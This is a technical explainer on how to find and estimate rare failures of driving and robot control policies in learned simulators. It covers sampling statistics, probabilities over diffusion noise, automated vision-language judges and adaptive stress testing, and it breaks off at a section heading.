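# Finding and estimating rare policy failures inside learned simulators

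## What a learned simulator is and why rare failures are hard to measure

A learned simulator is a machine-learning model that predicts how the world responds to a machine's actions. Engineers train it on recordings, such as footage of cars driving or robot arms handling objects. They then run a car's or robot's control software inside the model and watch for collisions, dropped objects and other failures that would be slow, costly or dangerous to provoke in reality. If the software fails often, a few hundred simulated runs are usually enough to find failures and estimate how often they happen. But software that is nearly ready for public use may fail only once in a million runs, which makes failures hard to find and their frequency even harder to estimate.

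### Policies, rollouts and kinds of simulator

The *policy* is the control software under test, and it maps observations to actions. A driving policy, for example, turns camera images and range measurements into steering and braking commands. The policy acts in a loop. It receives an observation and takes an action, the world changes, and it receives the next observation. A simulator replaces the world in this loop, generating the next state or observation from the history so far and the policy's latest action. One run of the loop from start to finish is a *rollout*, or simulated episode.

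Every rollout involves chance events, such as whether a pedestrian steps out or how much noise a sensor reading carries. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls these chance inputs disturbances. For a given policy and simulator, the full sequence of disturbances, x, determines everything that happens in an episode, so a probability distribution p(x) over sequences is also a distribution over episodes. The *nominal distribution* is the p(x) that the tester takes to represent ordinary operation, and it can come from expert judgement or data.

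Engineers have long simulated machines with hand-written programs that contain equations for motion, contact and friction. Somebody also has to model each object. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), lists three drawbacks: the equations simplify physics so that the program runs fast enough, preparing the objects takes a lot of work, and soft materials such as cloth are simulated poorly. A learned simulator replaces the equations with a neural network fitted to recordings. This saves much of the manual work, but it makes the simulator's errors harder to anticipate. An engineer can read a physics engine's assumptions in its code, such as that all bodies are rigid, and reason about when they fail. A network's errors depend on what the recordings contained, and nobody has a list of those errors.

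For driving, a simple test is to replay a recorded drive around the policy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a post by the driverless-taxi company, likens this to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic moves but nothing the policy does affects it. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded car behind hits it, causing a simulated crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Models of other road users address this by taking the positions, the speeds and the map, and generating what each car, cyclist and pedestrian does next, including in reaction to the policy. Engineers call this closed-loop simulation.

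*Latent dynamics models* work on a compressed description of the scene. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state. A dynamics network then uses this state and the action to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. Another network usually predicts a reward, which helps train policies by trial and error. Mei and colleagues describe these models as built on the assumption that the future depends only on the current state and action, and trained to reduce the gap between the predicted and recorded next states. They can be fast. Wang, Chou and colleagues' simulator for two-armed robots, presented in *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, runs at more than 50 frames a second on one graphics card.

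*Action-conditioned video models* generate camera images without an explicit state. They predict the next frames from the frames so far and the policy's next action. A policy that takes camera images as input can use these frames as it would real ones. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tests Google's robot policies this way, using the company's video generator, Veo. The models' typical errors are also visual. Mei and colleagues report objects that appear, vanish or deform against the laws of physics, and a cup that vanishes mid-grasp makes a rollout hard to score.

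The term *world model* covers more than video models, though many people reserve it for them. Google's *Project Genie* defines a world model as something that simulates an environment's dynamics, predicting how they evolve and how actions affect them. That definition would also cover a latent dynamics model.

### Two probabilities and three aims

p_real is the probability that the policy fails in one real-world episode, and p_sim is the probability that it fails in one episode of the learned simulator. The decision to put the policy on the road depends on p_real, but rollouts in the simulator estimate p_sim. The difference between the two is the *simulator bias*, and running more rollouts does not reduce it. For example, a traffic model might never generate a driver running a red light because its training recordings contained none. A billion rollouts would estimate p_sim very precisely,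 but p_sim would still exclude the crashes those drivers cause.

Testers also run rollouts for three different purposes, which Corso and colleagues distinguish formally. In *falsification*, testers search for any sequence x that makes the system violate a stated requirement, for instance that the car shall not collide with pedestrians. In *most-likely failure analysis*, they search for the x with the highest p(x) among those that end in failure. In *failure probability estimation*, they estimate the probability under p(x) that an episode ends in failure.

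A policy's most likely single failure may contribute little to its total failure probability. Suppose a car can have a rear-end crash through exactly one sequence of events, with probability 10⁻⁹. It can also scrape another car while merging in a million slightly different ways, each with probability 10⁻¹². The rear-end crash is the most likely single failure, but the merging scrapes have a total probability of 10⁻⁶, a thousand times as high. Engineers who fixed only the rear-end crash would barely reduce the overall failure rate.

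*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) makes a related criticism of falsification methods, which tend to converge on one failure, the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a tester who estimates the failure probability also finds failures and can then pick out the most likely one, so one task accomplishes all three. That is right, but estimation takes more work than finding a single failure. One counterexample, found by any method, is enough to prove that a requirement can fail, while an estimate has to account for every region where failures might lie, each weighted by its probability.

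Sometimes the probability of failure has to be estimated. Corso and colleagues note that acceptance and certification depend on it, and a search that finds no failures is hard to interpret without it. A plain-language guide to the same methods from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. For the simplest kind of test, statistics gives an exact answer.

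### What plain sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate p_sim is plain Monte Carlo, which means running n episodes drawn from the nominal distribution and taking the fraction in which the policy fails. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, call this method inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

Let p be the true probability. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rare event, we need to compare this error with p, because an estimate of one in a million is useless if it could be off by one in a thousand. Dividing the error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which is approximately 1/√(np) when p is small.

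A tester who runs n episodes, each with failure probability p, should expect to see np failures. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees, regardless of how many episodes pass without one. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or about 10⁸ episodes if p is 10⁻⁶. At that failure rate, a tester who stops at a million episodes has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and reporting an estimate of zero.

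A count of zero still puts an upper bound on the failure probability. If that probability were p, the chance of n independent episodes without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). Setting this equal to 5% gives np = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. For example, three thousand episodes without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, a probability above one in a thousand, but they do not establish whether the true figure is one in two thousand or one in a billion. If one failure occurs among the n episodes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

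| Failure probability | Episodes for a 10% relative error | Time on one machine, at a minute per episode | Clean episodes that put the 95% bound there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 thousand | 1 week | 300 |
| 1 in 10 thousand | 1 million | 2 years | 30 thousand |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 190 years | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 billion | 19,000 years | 300 million |

Adding machines shortens the wait proportionally, which is enough for the upper rows but not for the lowest unless each episode runs very quickly. *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), a lecture that draws on Mansur Arief's doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that demonstrating airplane-level safety would take five years with 16 simulations running in parallel. The policies that most need such a demonstration also take the most simulation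 to test because, as Corso and colleagues point out, this kind of validation often comes late in development, when failures can be extremely rare.

The same arithmetic applies to real driving, where adding computers does not add miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If some kind of crash had never occurred in those miles, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1.5 per 100 million miles. That bound assumes that the miles were comparable and the software stayed the same, but the software has changed. Waymo also reports tens of billions of miles in simulation. Ten billion of those without such a crash would give a bound 50 times tighter, but only on the simulated rate. Importance sampling and splitting, methods that make failures common in simulation and then correct the count, can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed, but they still estimate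 the simulated rate, p_sim.

### The Waymo World Model

The Waymo World Model, announced by Waymo in February 2026, is a good example of what companies now expect from a learned simulator. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from its sister company Google DeepMind that generates photorealistic, interactive environments. After further training, the model produces both camera images and lidar, the laser range data that Waymo's cars also rely on.

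An engineer can change the car's own driving in the simulation, for example to learn whether it could safely have gone ahead where it actually yielded. Methods that only reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D break down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, but Waymo reports that its generative model stays realistic on such routes. The engineer can also rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, or type a description to change the weather or create an entirely synthetic scene. A simulation can also start from ordinary dashcam footage, which the model converts into what the car's own sensors would have recorded.

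In its announcement, Waymo says that most simulators in the industry learn only from driving their makers have recorded. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, which the company says allows it to "explore situations that were never directly observed by our fleet". Its examples include a tornado, an elephant, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

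This probably helps falsification a lot, since a tester can request a scene instead of waiting years for one. It helps estimation less, because generating a tornado on request gives no indication of how often a car would meet one. The announcement also consists of demonstrations, with no measurements of how closely the water, animals or other drivers in an invented scene behave like real ones.

Google announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on 28 October 2026 and opened it only to selected testers, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists several remaining limitations, including objects and details that drift as a simulation runs, imperfect copies of real places, and sessions of only a few minutes. It also lists accurate interaction among several independent agents as an open research problem. These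 limitations may not carry over unchanged to Waymo's model, which is adapted to driving and has a variant for longer scenes, but traffic consists mostly of interaction among several independent agents.

Meanwhile, failures keep occurring on real roads. A notice from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, describes a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems, which the company reported on 1 May. The software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. The February demonstrations had included flood water, but the notice does not mention simulation, so we can't tell whether Waymo had never simulated this case or had simulated it and got reassuring results. At the end of November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. They had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important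 Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Testers want learned simulators for failures that are too rare to observe, but for the same reason, the recordings behind the simulator contain few of these failures or none. The simulator therefore has to extrapolate, and testers have hardly any real data to check the result against. Wang and colleagues warn users of their online demo that if they push the robot arms where the training data never went, "the cloth will look strange". That kind of error is easy to notice, but a wrong estimate of how often a one-in-a-million crash occurs is not. Good agreement on common outcomes is only limited evidence that a simulator gets rare failures right. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which compares generated rollouts with reference executions, found that models with stronger agreement on success could still misrepresent which failures occurred. Waymo itself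 maintains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when they drive fully autonomously.

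## Defining the failure, the source of chance and the judge

Before running any episodes, the tester decides which quantities vary between episodes, how probable each value is, and which outcomes count as failures. The policy's failure probability depends on these choices, so two testers who choose differently can report very different failure rates for the same policy in the same simulator without either making a mistake.

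### What varies between episodes

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) sets up three tests with different sources of chance. In one, a controller balances a pole on a cart, and only a disturbance force on the cart varies. In another, a car approaches a crosswalk, and both the pedestrian's movement and the car's sensor noise vary. The third tests aircraft collision-avoidance software in a simulator with its own models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. Controlling each model separately would be laborious, so the tester varies only the seeds of the random-number generators. Seeds work with almost any simulator, but neighbouring seeds give unrelated episodes, so a search cannot turn a near miss into a collision by changing the seed slightly.

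Whatever the tester holds fixed becomes a condition on the result. The crosswalk test always starts with the car 35 metres away, travelling at 11.2 metres per second, and a pedestrian about to cross. A failure probability of one in a thousand would mean that the policy fails in one in a thousand such encounters. Converting that into a rate per mile would also require knowing how often such encounters happen. The choice of scenes can add conditions that are easier to overlook. In one of its simulated environments, *WorldFailBench* kept only scenes in which an expert planner could complete the task, and switched off clutter and lighting changes. That makes sense for comparing simulators, but a failure rate from those scenes excludes every failure that clutter or bad light would cause.

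A learned simulator adds its own randomness. *WorldFailBench* distinguishes seeds for the scene, the policy (many robot policies sample their actions) and the video generator. One of the generators it tested uses seed 42 + k for the kth block of video. If every episode uses these seeds, block k always starts from the same noise, so the results don't show what the generator would have produced from different noise.

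### Simulators with explicit probabilities

To search for likely failures or estimate their total probability, the tester needs p(x), or at least the ratio between two probabilities. Some learned simulators supply it directly. A network with Gaussian outputs produces a mean and a variance for each number in the next state, and the simulator draws the next state from that distribution. A network with categorical outputs produces a list of probabilities instead, for example 60% that the car ahead keeps its speed, 30% that it brakes and 10% that it changes lanes. Either way, the tester can read off the probability, or the probability density for a continuous quantity, of each draw. Multiplying these gives the value for the whole episode, so its logarithm is a sum:

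log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In the crosswalk test, Koren and colleagues replace the log-probability with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its mean, allowing for correlations. This is convenient, but it can rank episodes differently, because the log-density of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance. Suppose one episode has a single disturbance of 4 standard deviations and another has four disturbances of 1.5. The first episode looks more likely because its total distance is 4, compared with 6 for the second. But its squared distances total 16, compared with 9, so the second episode is about 33 times as likely.

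### Diffusion models and probability over noise

Many video world models are diffusion models, which do not allow such a lookup. A diffusion model starts from an array of random Gaussian numbers and removes noise from it step by step until a video remains. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) note in *STRESSDREAM* that density estimates for large generative models can be intractable or require too much computation to be practical.

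Fortunately, the tester can do without the density of the video. With a deterministic sampler, the same noise, earlier frames and actions always produce the same video. Seo and colleagues treat the video as a function f(ε, h, a) of the noise ε, the earlier frames h and the actions a. Once h and a are fixed, all the remaining chance is in ε, and its density has a simple formula. It is proportional to exp(−‖ε‖²/2), where ‖ε‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries of ε. The density ratio between two noise vectors is therefore

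exp((‖ε₂‖² − ‖ε₁‖²)/2).

The values of ε for which the video shows a failure form a region of noise space, and the failure probability for this clip is the probability that a Gaussian draw lands in that region. If the tester draws noise from an altered distribution to see more failures, weighting each failure by the ratio of the original density to the altered one corrects the count. In a full episode, each new clip needs fresh noise and the policy reacts to the earlier clips, so x includes the noise for every clip, the starting scene and the policy's own random draws.

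Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, obtain probability ratios another way, by replacing the deterministic sampler with one that adds fresh Gaussian noise during denoising. The new sampler is designed to leave the distribution of finished videos unchanged. Each denoising step is then a Gaussian draw with a known density. They use the ratios to train their simulator, but a tester could use the same method for estimation. Each ratio applies to a single path from noise to video, and many paths could end in nearly the same video.

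Both methods give probabilities under the simulator, so they describe p_sim and not p_real.

### The typical set

The Gaussian density is highest at ε = 0, but when the noise has many dimensions, a tester who draws it at random will almost never get a value close to zero. A biased coin shows the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but real sequences contain about 600 heads because vastly more sequences have about that many.

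If the noise ε has D entries, ‖ε‖² is a sum of D squares that each average 1, so the length ‖ε‖ is close to √D. Seo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the length approaches only about 0.7 as D grows. One of their simulators, the driving model Vista, generates 25 frames at a time and represents each as 4 × 72 × 128 numbers. That makes D = 921,600 and √D = 960, so practically every draw has a length between 957 and 963. The density at zero is e^460,800 times as high as on this thin shell, but nearly all draws land on the shell, which is called the *typical set*.

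A noise vector can have the right length and still be atypical. A vector whose entries all equal 1 has a length of exactly √D and the same density as an ordinary draw, but it looks nothing like random noise. A search through noise space therefore has to check for patterns as well as length.

The "most likely failure" is a poor target for a video model. A search for the densest noise that still produces a failure moves towards zero, where the network has had hardly any training. Seo and colleagues found that people became blurry or turned into vehicles when the noise was outside the typical set. Density also depends on the choice of variable. The densest walking speed does not generally correspond to the densest crossing time, even though each determines the other. The total probability of failure is the same whichever variable the tester uses. When only a few physical disturbances vary, the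 densest failure is still useful to show an engineer. With nearly a million noise entries, sampling failures in proportion to their probability, or estimating the total probability of failure, is more useful.

### Scoring the outcome

If the simulator outputs positions and speeds, a formula can decide what counts as a failure. For the aircraft software, Koren and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a more general score called robustness. It is positive when an episode meets the requirement and negative when it does not, and its size shows by how much. If a gripper must close within 0.25 metres of a table, for example, closing at 0.10 metres could score +0.15 and closing at 0.30 metres could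 score −0.05. A search can work on lowering this score long before it finds a failure.

Formulas are also sometimes wrong. Wan and colleagues describe a tool for attacking robot policies. Its rule for unsafe states flagged 2 of 50 rollouts without any attack. A video model outputs only pixels, so another program must extract positions before a formula can use them.

People can judge the video instead. In the Veo evaluation of Google's robot policies, a person scored each generated rollout. But watching a million one-minute rollouts would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Most large evaluations therefore use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images and text.

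Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave GPT-4o sampled frames and the task description, and asked whether the robot had succeeded. GPT-4o labelled 5% of successes as failures on videos from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and 19% on videos of real robots from the RT-1 dataset. The paper emphasises that GPT-4o rarely labelled failures as successes, which would make a policy look better than it is. But when a policy almost always succeeds, mislabelled successes distort the estimated failure rate far more than mislabelled failures do.

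Other evaluations report good agreement with people. In *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a specially trained judge scored more than 5,000 videos on a four-level scale and gave the same score as human raters 87.8% of the time. *WorldExam* (2026) used 5,793 checklist items, each labelled by majority vote among three people. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.90 for completing goals but only 0.70 for social interaction. In *WorldFailBench*, two vision-language models agreed on 90.1% of outcomes, and an expert settled the rest. When people audited cases where the models agreed, they reached the same verdict 97% of the time.

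Tu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge generated rollouts of six policies, 540 in all. The resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. That is strong evidence that the method can rank policies, but it reveals little about how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge catches a fraction s of failures and wrongly flags a fraction α of safe rollouts. A policy with failure rate p then appears to fail at the rate

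q = s·p + α(1 − p).

If s and α are the same for every policy and s is larger than α, q rises linearly with p, so their correlation is 1 even if α is 20%.

### Where automated judges go wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 automated judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, and guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash is a 2025 model, so newer ones may do better. The judges did well when an object's visible motion showed whether the attempt had succeeded. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, none exceeded 0.60. The judges also tended to label ambiguous attempts as successes.

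In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), no model used as a judge exceeded about 63% accuracy in classifying the outcomes of simulated rollouts. Some models reported that the gripper had touched an object when it had touched nothing. One model labelled more than half of a policy's successful runs as grasping failures.

Adding judges helped only slightly in Navasardyan and colleagues' test, where a majority vote among the three best scored 0.78 and the best one alone scored 0.76. Choosing judges because they agree can also favor judges that make the same errors. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) tried three vision-language models and kept the two that agreed most. But in Navasardyan and colleagues' test, the two judges with the most similar errors both answered "failure" almost regardless of the video.

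Generated video is even harder to judge. Wan and colleagues cite a test by the developers of GE-Sim 2.0, a robot simulator, in which one judge's accuracy differed by eight points between generated and recorded videos of the same tasks. The developers attributed the gap to visual artefacts. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the evaluation became less accurate when the judge also used the wrist camera to score success, because the generated wrist images contained more artefacts.

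Evaluations also differ on how a judge should treat artefacts. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) instructs its judge to penalise objects that move without being touched, objects that keep moving towards the goal after the gripper has withdrawn, and sudden jumps to the finished state. *WorldFailBench* tells its judges to ignore artefacts unless they prevent a verdict, and allows the answer "unjudgeable". When failures are rare, this choice can determine the estimated failure rate. If a million rollouts contain 100 clear failures and 1,000 unjudgeable videos, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1 to 11 in 10,000.

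It helps to measure the judge's errors separately from the simulator's. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) does this by testing its judge on 1,000 rollouts from a conventional simulator, where a program checks whether the task succeeded. It also compares the judge's verdicts on generated videos with the majority verdict of human viewers, who consider only what the video shows. *WorldArena* (2026) instead has its judge compare the last frames of a generated video with those of a reference recording. A simulator error can then look like a policy failure, and newly generated scenes have no recording to compare against.

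### The base-rate problem

Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 simulated rollouts, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of safe rollouts. In a million rollouts, the judge flags about 100 failures and about 10,000 safe rollouts. The raw estimate of the failure rate is then about 1%, roughly 100 times too high, and only about 1 in 100 flagged rollouts is a failure.

Missed failures distort the estimate much less than false alarms do. If the judge caught only 70 of the 100 failures and raised no false alarms, the estimate would be 30% too low. Misses lower the estimate by the fraction of failures missed, whereas false alarms add a nearly constant amount however safe the policy becomes.

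The table shows how low the judge's false-alarm rate has to be in this example. The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of safe rollouts the judge would have to classify without a false alarm to show that its rate is that low.

| Safe rollouts wrongly flagged | False alarms per million rollouts | Raw estimate ÷ true rate | Safe rollouts needed to show this at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
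| 1% | 10,000 | 101 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1.1 | 300,000 |

Even if the judge raised no false alarms on 1,000 safe videos, that would only show that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.3%, and a rate near that limit could still make the estimate 31 times too high.

Subtracting the expected false alarms corrects the estimate only if the tester knows α precisely. Rearranging the earlier formula gives p = (q − α)/(s − α). If the tester believes α is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the corrected estimate is still 11 times too high. If the tester believes it is 1.1%, the estimate is negative.

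### What a second review repairs

A second review works much better. People can watch the roughly 10,100 flagged videos in about 170 hours, while all million would take nearly 17,000. If they judge every flagged video correctly, the false alarms disappear and the count returns to 100. But they have to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming just 1% of the false alarms adds about 100 to the count and doubles the estimated rate. They can also confirm only that a video shows a failure, which may still be a simulator error.

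This review cannot recover failures that the first judge missed. If the judge missed 30, they are scattered among about 990,000 unflagged videos, and a random check of 10,000 would most likely find none. Setting the first judge to flag more videos is better, although it adds reviewing. The tester can also estimate s by running the judge on known failures, then divide the confirmed count by s, provided that the known failures resemble the ones in the test.

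These calculations assume that the judge is as accurate on the test rollouts as on the videos used to check it, but a search for failures can break that assumption. Wan and colleagues warn that a judge that is accurate on average may still score some regions wrongly, and that a search against the score can find those regions. If a search rewards the verdict "failure", it will favour both real failures and safe rollouts that the judge mislabels as failures. The tester therefore needs to measure the false-alarm rate again on the rollouts that the search returns.

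## Searching for likely failures with falsification and adaptive stress testing

When failures are rare, random sampling is inefficient because nearly every episode ends without one. Testers therefore usually score each episode by how close it came to failing and use that score to choose the next one. In falsification, they search for any failure, while in *adaptive stress testing* (AST), they search for the most likely one.

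### Robustness as a score to minimise

The usual score is robustness, which turns negative when an episode violates the requirement. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate it with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The robustness ρ of an episode is then

ρ = 120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds).

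The tester controls seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. If the throttle is fully open for the first three settings and closed afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about +0.4 and the car passes. If the throttle stays open throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the robustness is about −0.2, so this episode is a counterexample. The first episode's robustness shows that it nearly failed, whereas a pass-or-fail result would be the same as if the car had never moved.

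More complicated requirements combine several margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. For example, two aircraft avoid a near mid-air collision as long as they are always at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. The margin at any moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500 feet) and (vertical distance − 100 feet), so the robustness of the episode is the smallest such margin over time.

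These minima and maxima make robustness awkward to minimise, because a small change in the input can switch which moment or which margin counts, so the score is not smooth. Robustness also depends on the units of each variable. Suppose a car must stay below a speed of 120 and below 5,000 engine revolutions per minute. At a speed of 100 and 4,600 revolutions, the margins are 20 and 400. The robustness is 20, so a search tries to push the speed towards its limit, although the engine is proportionally closer to its own. Testers can rescale the variables, but Corso and colleagues point out that this requires knowing each variable's range, which testers may not know in advance.

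### Random search, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation

Random search tries inputs independently and ignores their scores, so it is slow but can't be misled by a bad score. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) compared search methods, allowing up to 300 simulations per attempt. Random sampling found a counterexample on every attempt for only one benchmark requirement.

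The *cross-entropy method* starts from a broad probability distribution over inputs. The tester might draw 100 inputs, keep the 10 with the lowest robustness, fit a new distribution to those 10, and draw the next 100 from it. In the car example, the selected inputs open the throttle early, so the next batch contains more inputs that do this. After a few rounds, most inputs may cause failures. However, the distribution can narrow around the first kind of failure it reaches and stop producing others. The same procedure can build a proposal distribution for importance sampling.

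*Bayesian optimisation* suits simulations that take a lot of time or compute. After each run, the tester updates a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried inputs and the uncertainty of each prediction. One common rule is to try the input with the lowest plausible robustness. Suppose the model predicts 5 for one input, with a standard deviation of 1, and 8 for another, with a standard deviation of 6. Two standard deviations below the prediction is 3 for the first and −4 for the second, so the tester tries the second. Gaussian processes work poorly with many dimensions or many data points. They can handle ten throttle and brake settings, but searching over the 921,600 noise entries of a video model like Vista requires other methods.

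Some testers train a neural network to guide the search. In *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024), trained generators mostly matched or beat random search but did clearly worse on one benchmark. The paper concludes that the generators find failures more effectively if the network that predicts robustness is accurate for tests close to failure. When failures are rare, the network has the least data on those tests.

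Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, guard against such errors by mixing two sources of tests. They first train a failure predictor on a stand-in for the policy, then correct it with results from the policy itself. With probability ε, they draw the next starting situation from the nominal distribution p. Otherwise, they keep drawing until the predictor flags a situation as dangerous. The resulting distribution is

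q(s) = ε·p(s) + (1 − ε)·p(s | flagged).

Yang and colleagues note that this eventually samples every failure state, but it can take a long time. If ε is 0.1 and the predictor misses a group of failures with a total probability of one in a million, those failures turn up once in ten million tests, compared with once in a million under plain sampling.

Language models can also guide the search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave one the names of the car's inputs and outputs, the results of earlier simulations, and the moment at which each came closest to failing. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing falsification tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. For six requirements, it typically found a failure on the first simulation, which a purely numerical method could do only by luck. A language model can guess from the name "throttle", as a person would, that pressing it could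 break a speed limit. The benchmarks are also public, so the model's training data may have included similar examples.

Falsification can also take place inside a learned simulator. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) start with a single experiment on the system and train a network to predict how quickly each part of the system's state changes. They convert the network into explicit formulas, which lets a solver calculate how each change in the input affects robustness. The solver proposes an input that should cause a failure, and they try it on the original system. If the system does not fail, they add the new recording to the training data and repeat the loop. On benchmarks, they needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that do not model the system's dynamics.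 *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes older tools that used the same loop with simpler models.

### How adaptive stress testing rewards likely failures

Holding the throttle open for 20 seconds breaks the speed limit, but the robustness score doesn't measure how often anyone drives like that. In many settings a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve into a car's lane too late for any policy to avoid the crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) therefore searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

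The tester is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. At each step t, it observes the simulator's state s_t and chooses a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The policy under test responds, and the simulator moves to the next state. The agent receives

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end, where p is the nominal distribution;
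- a fixed bonus R_E if the episode ends in failure;
- a penalty of −d if it ends without one, where d measures how far the episode stayed from failure.

The penalty helps early in the search, when no episode fails. An agent that brings two aircraft within 600 feet of each other scores higher than one that leaves them a mile apart, so it has a score to improve on.

An episode that fails at step T has the total reward

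R_E + log p(x₀ | s₀) + … + log p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}) = R_E + log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the whole sequence. R_E is the same for every failure, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. (Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's convexity, but it only requires that the logarithm is increasing.)

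### An example with two failure paths

Suppose a learned traffic model gives the probability of each road user's next move, and a test lasts three steps. In path A, the car ahead slows, then brakes hard, then stays stopped, and the policy hits it. In path B, a cyclist rides straight on, drifts towards the lane, then swerves into it. In a third, ordinary episode, the policy passes everyone with 4 metres to spare. The bonus for failure is 100, and d is the distance in metres.

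| Episode | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Sum of natural logs | Bonus or penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: car brakes | 0.1, 0.01, 0.2 | 0.0002 | −8.5 | +100 | 91.5 |
| B: cyclist swerves | 0.5, 0.02, 0.001 | 0.00001 | −11.5 | +100 | 88.5 |
| Ordinary, no failure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | −0.3 | −4 | −4.3 |

If the search works, it returns path A. The two failures differ by 3 in total reward, so A is about e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as B. Without the bonus, the ordinary episode would have the highest total reward, −4.3 against −8.5. The bonus therefore has to be large enough that even an unlikely failure scores higher than a near miss.

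Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but Lee and colleagues use no discount because it would distort this search. If each step counted half as much as the one before, A's log-probabilities would add up to −5.0 and B's to −4.4. The search would then return B instead of A, because B's least likely event comes last and so counts least.

If A and B are the only failures, path A accounts for 95% of p_sim. If the cyclist can swerve in 200 slightly different ways, each as likely as B, p_sim is about ten times as high and path A accounts for 9% of it. The search returns path A with the same reward in both cases.

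Koren and colleagues say that the most likely failure provides a bound, because no other failure is more likely. This bounds the probability of each individual failure, but bounding the total probability of failure requires multiplying by the number of possible failure paths. With three possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are about 7 × 10²³ sequences, so the bound on the total is usually far above 1 and therefore useless. Even the bound on individual failures holds only if the search has found the most likely one, and Koren and colleagues warn that AST can settle on a path that is merely better than its neighbours.

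### Tree search over random seeds

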